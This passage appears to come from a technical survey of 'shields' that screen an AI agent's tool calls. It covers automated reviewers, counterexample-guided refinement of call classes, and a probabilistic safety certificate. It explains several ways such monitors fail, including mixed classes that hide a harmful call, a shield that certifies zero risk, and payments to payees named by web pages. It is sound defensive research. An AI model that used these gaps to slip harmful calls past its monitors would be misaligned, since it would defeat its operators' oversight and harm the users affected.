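Three security experts independently labelled the 200 situations and agreed on 186. Two of eight automated reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 situations used for testing. A third, which looks only for harmful content, permitted all 80 authorised operations and 72 of the 80 unauthorised ones. Its categories describe the content of a request, which was the same whether or not the operation was authorised.

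A low number of successful attacks can hide a reviewer's inability to tell authorised operations from unauthorised ones. In one run, a reviewer let through none of the 80 unauthorised operations, but only 10 of the 80 authorised ones. It had often replied in a format that the surrounding software couldn't read, and the software treated those replies as refusals. This blocked 58 of the unauthorised operations, and the reviewer actually refused only the other 22. When the software forced the replies into a fixed format, 71 authorised operations went through, and still no unauthorised ones.

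Some organisations keep their permissions in a policy engine, a program that computes from stored rules who may do what. The checker can then query the engine, and there is little reason to have a language model estimate the answer instead. Jing and colleagues gave language models 1,215 requests from public examples for two such engines, OpenFGA and Cedar. The best model's decisions matched the engines' on 99.1% of requests, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Adding a second model that could veto the first removed the wrong approval but caused 171 more permitted requests to be refused.

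Two calls in the same class can differ in danger because of what earlier calls did. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads credentials and then contacts an outside service. The exposed state already covers this sequence in the running example, but other sequences require recording other facts. ActGov, for example, records whether the agent has made a bank transfer, and one of its rules then forbids reading the account again unless the task requires it. This rule wouldn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice. Preventing that requires a record of the invoices already paid.

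**What a file now contains.** The command `bash build.sh` runs whatever is in the file at that moment, and `npm test` runs whatever command the project's settings specify. A hash of the file, like the one Jing's gate records, shows that the contents have changed, but not whether the new contents are harmful. In the running example, the abstract state could record whether the agent has changed any script since a person last reviewed the project. If it has, the shield could escalate commands that run project code.

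### Refinement guided by counterexamples

To repair a mixed class, the designer has to find a question that separates its harmless calls from its harmful ones. Program verification has a standard procedure for this, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains that the procedure can start with a very coarse model of a program, even one with no predicates. A tool searches the model for a path to an error and checks whether the real program can follow it. If it can, the tool has found a bug. If not, the path exists only because the model treats different states as one, so the tool adds a predicate that splits them and searches again.

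The procedure can be adapted to a shield as follows:

1. Compute the table with the current classes and states.
2. Find a call that the shield handles wrongly, either a harmless one it refuses or a harmful one it permits.
3. Look for a call in the same class and state that needs the opposite answer. If there is none, correct the table entry and leave the class alone.
4. Find a question that separates the two calls, and add it to the class or to the state.
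5. Recompute the table and repeat the earlier tests.

Suppose the running example starts with a single class for all fetches, and the operator has added two rules. The agent may not change any web page, and it may pay only accounts that the user has named. Three rounds could go like this:

| Round | Wrong decision | Call that needs the opposite answer | New question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the exposed state, the shield refuses to fetch a page from the company's wiki | A fetch from an outside site | Does the host belong to the company? |
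| 2 | The shield permits a request that deletes a wiki page | A request that reads the same page | Does the HTTP method only read? |
| 3 | The shield permits a payment to an account named by a web page | The identical payment, requested by the user | Did the user name the payee? |

Only the first of these mistakes was a wrong refusal. If the shield instead refuses every class until someone shows that all its members are harmless, most counterexamples are complaints about refusals, and each round adds permissions instead of closing a security hole.

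A verification tool has the complete program and can often prove whether a path to an error is real. Nobody has a complete model of what a shell command might do, so a shield's designer has to rely on logs, tests and people's judgement. A mixed class can go unnoticed if none of these covers one of its harmful calls.

AutoSpec automates part of the search. It starts with expert-written rules, a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent, and recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. In each round, it collects the runs that the rules misclassify. A logic solver then looks for predicates that are common in the missed unsafe runs and rare in the false alarms, or the other way round. AutoSpec uses these predicates to build possible edits, such as adding an exception for temporary files to a rule against deleting files, and keeps the best one.

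The solver matters because 24 yes-or-no predicates allow about 16.8 million combinations of answers. On 291 runs of agents that execute code or control robots, AutoSpec needed four or five rounds and removed up to 94% of the false alarms. It reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs the rules catch with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

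A high F1 score isn't enough for a shield. AutoSpec can accept an edit that removes many false alarms but misses one more unsafe run, a trade that the soundness condition forbids. AutoSpec is better suited to proposing a split, which the designer then checks separately.

In ActGov, a language model drafts the rules, and the solver Z3 searches for a combination of recorded facts that the rules would permit but a fixed safety requirement forbids. Each combination it finds is a counterexample and leads to another round. The search can be exhaustive because every fact has a finite list of values. However, it can't find a hazard that none of the facts describes, and it depends on the language model having labelled the facts correctly.

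Refinement also fits the classes and rules to the tasks that supplied the counterexamples. When Zhang and colleagues applied each benchmark's rules to the other, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks. It completed 10.0% on AgentDyn, compared with 60.0% under rules made for that benchmark, and 22.4% on AgentDojo, compared with 75.5%. An operator who gives an agent new tools will probably have to repeat much of the refinement.

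### How the number of classes grows

With the distinctions introduced so far, the running example has 27 classes:

| Tool | Distinctions | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | workspace, secret, system, elsewhere, network path | 5 |
| `fetch_url` | internal or external host; method that reads or writes | 4 |
| `run_sql` | read, insert, update, delete, schema change, administration | 6 |
| `pay` | small, large, over or unclassified amount; approved or other payee | 8 |
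| `bash` | reads the workspace, also writes to it, runs project code, unclassified | 4 |

HALT and the unreadable calls to the first three tools would add a few more classes. The four `bash` classes are already a simplification. If a shell command's class were instead the set of its parts' classes, and each part could belong to any of the other 23 classes, there would be more than eight million possible sets.

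Adding one yes-or-no question about every call, such as whether untrusted content may have influenced it, doubles the 27 classes to 54. Adding ten such questions would give 27,648. Labelling one argument of every call with one of ActGov's six sources would give 162. Each yes-or-no fact added to the abstract state can also double the number of states, and therefore the size of the table. With two states, 27 classes need 54 table entries. Adding one more question and one more fact brings this to 216.

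Asking a question only where the answer matters adds far fewer classes than asking it everywhere. Whether the user named the payee matters only for `pay`, so asking this adds eight classes and brings the total to 35.

A computer can store far larger tables than these, but someone has to justify every entry, which is harder. If the shield's safety depends on statistics from logs, each split also leaves fewer examples per class.

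### Baheri and Wei's certificate

Baheri and Wei use such logs to calculate an upper limit on the risk of harm. Their certificate bounds the probability that an agent behind the shield reaches an unsafe state within T calls. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The next abstract state depends only on the current state and the class of the call, and on nothing else in the transcript.
2. An unsafe state is permanent.
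3. HALT leads from any other state to a safe stop.
4. The outcome of a call doesn't depend on which model made it. This holds only if the class or the state records every argument that matters.

The designer must also list every state that each class of call could lead to, because leaving one out can make the bound false. Including extra states only makes the bound looser.

The logs show how often a class of call in a given state led to each possible next state. These frequencies are only estimates, so the method considers every probability distribution within a distance β of them:

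β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of logged outcomes for this pair of state and class, m is the number of states the pair could lead to, R is the number of pairs with an uncertain outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. The designer has to fix n before looking at the logs. If the logs contain fewer than n examples of the pair, the method assumes nothing about it beyond the list of possible outcomes.

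The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability. Moving 5% of the probability from one outcome to another therefore gives a distance of 0.1.

The calculation then works backwards from the end of the task. With no calls left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. With t calls left, the method assumes that the agent makes the worst permitted call and that the worst distribution within β is the true one:

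V(t, s) = max Σ q(s′) · V(t − 1, s′)

The maximum is over all permitted classes and all distributions q within β of the observed frequencies. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is at most V(T, s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This bound holds for every model at once, so an operator can replace the model without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, permissions, classes and definition of harm stay the same.

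As a rough example, suppose there are 54 pairs, each with two possible outcomes and 1,000 logged examples, and δ is 0.05. Then β is about 0.124, so the calculation can move up to 6.2% of the probability to the worse outcome. If that outcome is harm, the bound for one call is 6.2%, even if none of the 1,000 logged calls did any damage. For 20 such calls, the bound is about 72%, and lowering that to 5% would take nearly 600,000 examples per pair. A shield built this way will therefore tend to forbid any class that could cause harm directly, whether or not the logs contain an accident.

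The same formula shows the drawback of splitting classes. If every class splits in two and the total number of logged calls stays the same, each pair has only 500 examples and β rises to about 0.183.

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to avoid a block in the middle for 16 steps, with a 16% chance of slipping at each step. The method used 12,000 logged episodes to build a shield with a certified risk of at most 7.2%. The true worst-case risk was 0.9%, so the bound held but was eight times the true risk. The shield also forbade half of all state-action pairs. The bound held in all 200 repetitions with fresh logs, half of which used only 2,500 episodes.

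The caution proved worthwhile in the simulated file system, where the logs came from a competent agent that never took a dangerous route. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing, and an adversary caused harm in every repetition. Baheri and Wei's shield prevented all harm while forbidding 4.2% of the pairs. Another shield, which forbade everything that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs, also prevented all harm but forbade 80.2% of the pairs.

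None of the seven controllers described earlier caused harm behind this shield, and the test shows with 95% confidence that their average rate of unsafe episodes is below 0.29%.

### What a mixed class does to the certificate

The first assumption may not hold exactly, because the abstract state can omit something in the transcript that affects what happens next. Let η be the largest distance between the outcome distributions that two transcripts in the same abstract state can produce for the same class of call. Baheri and Wei prove that the certificate remains valid if the designer adds η to β, and that this raises the bound by at most Tη/2.

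If η = 0.01, the transcript can change the probability of harm by half a percentage point per call. Over T = 20 calls, the extra risk is 20 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.1, so a certified risk of 5% could rise to as much as 15%.

Now suppose a permitted class has one harmless member, which always leads to a safe state, and one catastrophic member, which always leads to an unsafe state. After one transcript the agent chooses the harmless call, and after another the catastrophic one. The abstract state is the same both times:

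| | Probability of a safe state | Probability of an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|
| After the first transcript | 1 | 0 |
| After the second transcript | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The differences add up to η = 2, the largest distance possible. The extra term is then 1 for a single call and 20 for 20 calls. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound rules nothing out. The same is true over 20 calls in a milder case. If the agent chooses the catastrophic member 30% of the time after one transcript and 10% after the other, η is 0.4 and the extra term is 4. Forbidding the class restores a useful bound, but also blocks its harmless member.

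If the designer believes that the class is harmless and leaves the unsafe state off the list of outcomes, the calculation can certify a risk of zero for a shield that permits a catastrophe. This mistake is harder to notice than an empty bound. The logs may not reveal it, because every logged outcome is safe if the agent that produced them always chose the harmless member of the class. The danger then appears only when another model or an attacker chooses a harmful one. The fourth assumption excludes this case, but a mixed class can violate that assumption.

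Baheri and Wei offer a partial test of whether the next state still depends on the previous one once the current state and action are known. It found no such dependence in either environment. When they removed the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven pairs it could examine. The test can detect only differences that appear in the logs, so it can show that a set of facts is inadequate but not that it is sufficient.

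Splitting the class solves the problem in this example. Within each of the two new classes, every call has the same outcome, so η falls to zero and the shield can permit one class and forbid the other. But if the designer found the split by studying the logs, the certificate's guarantee no longer covers that choice. Baheri and Wei therefore advise using separate logs to develop the abstraction and to certify it.
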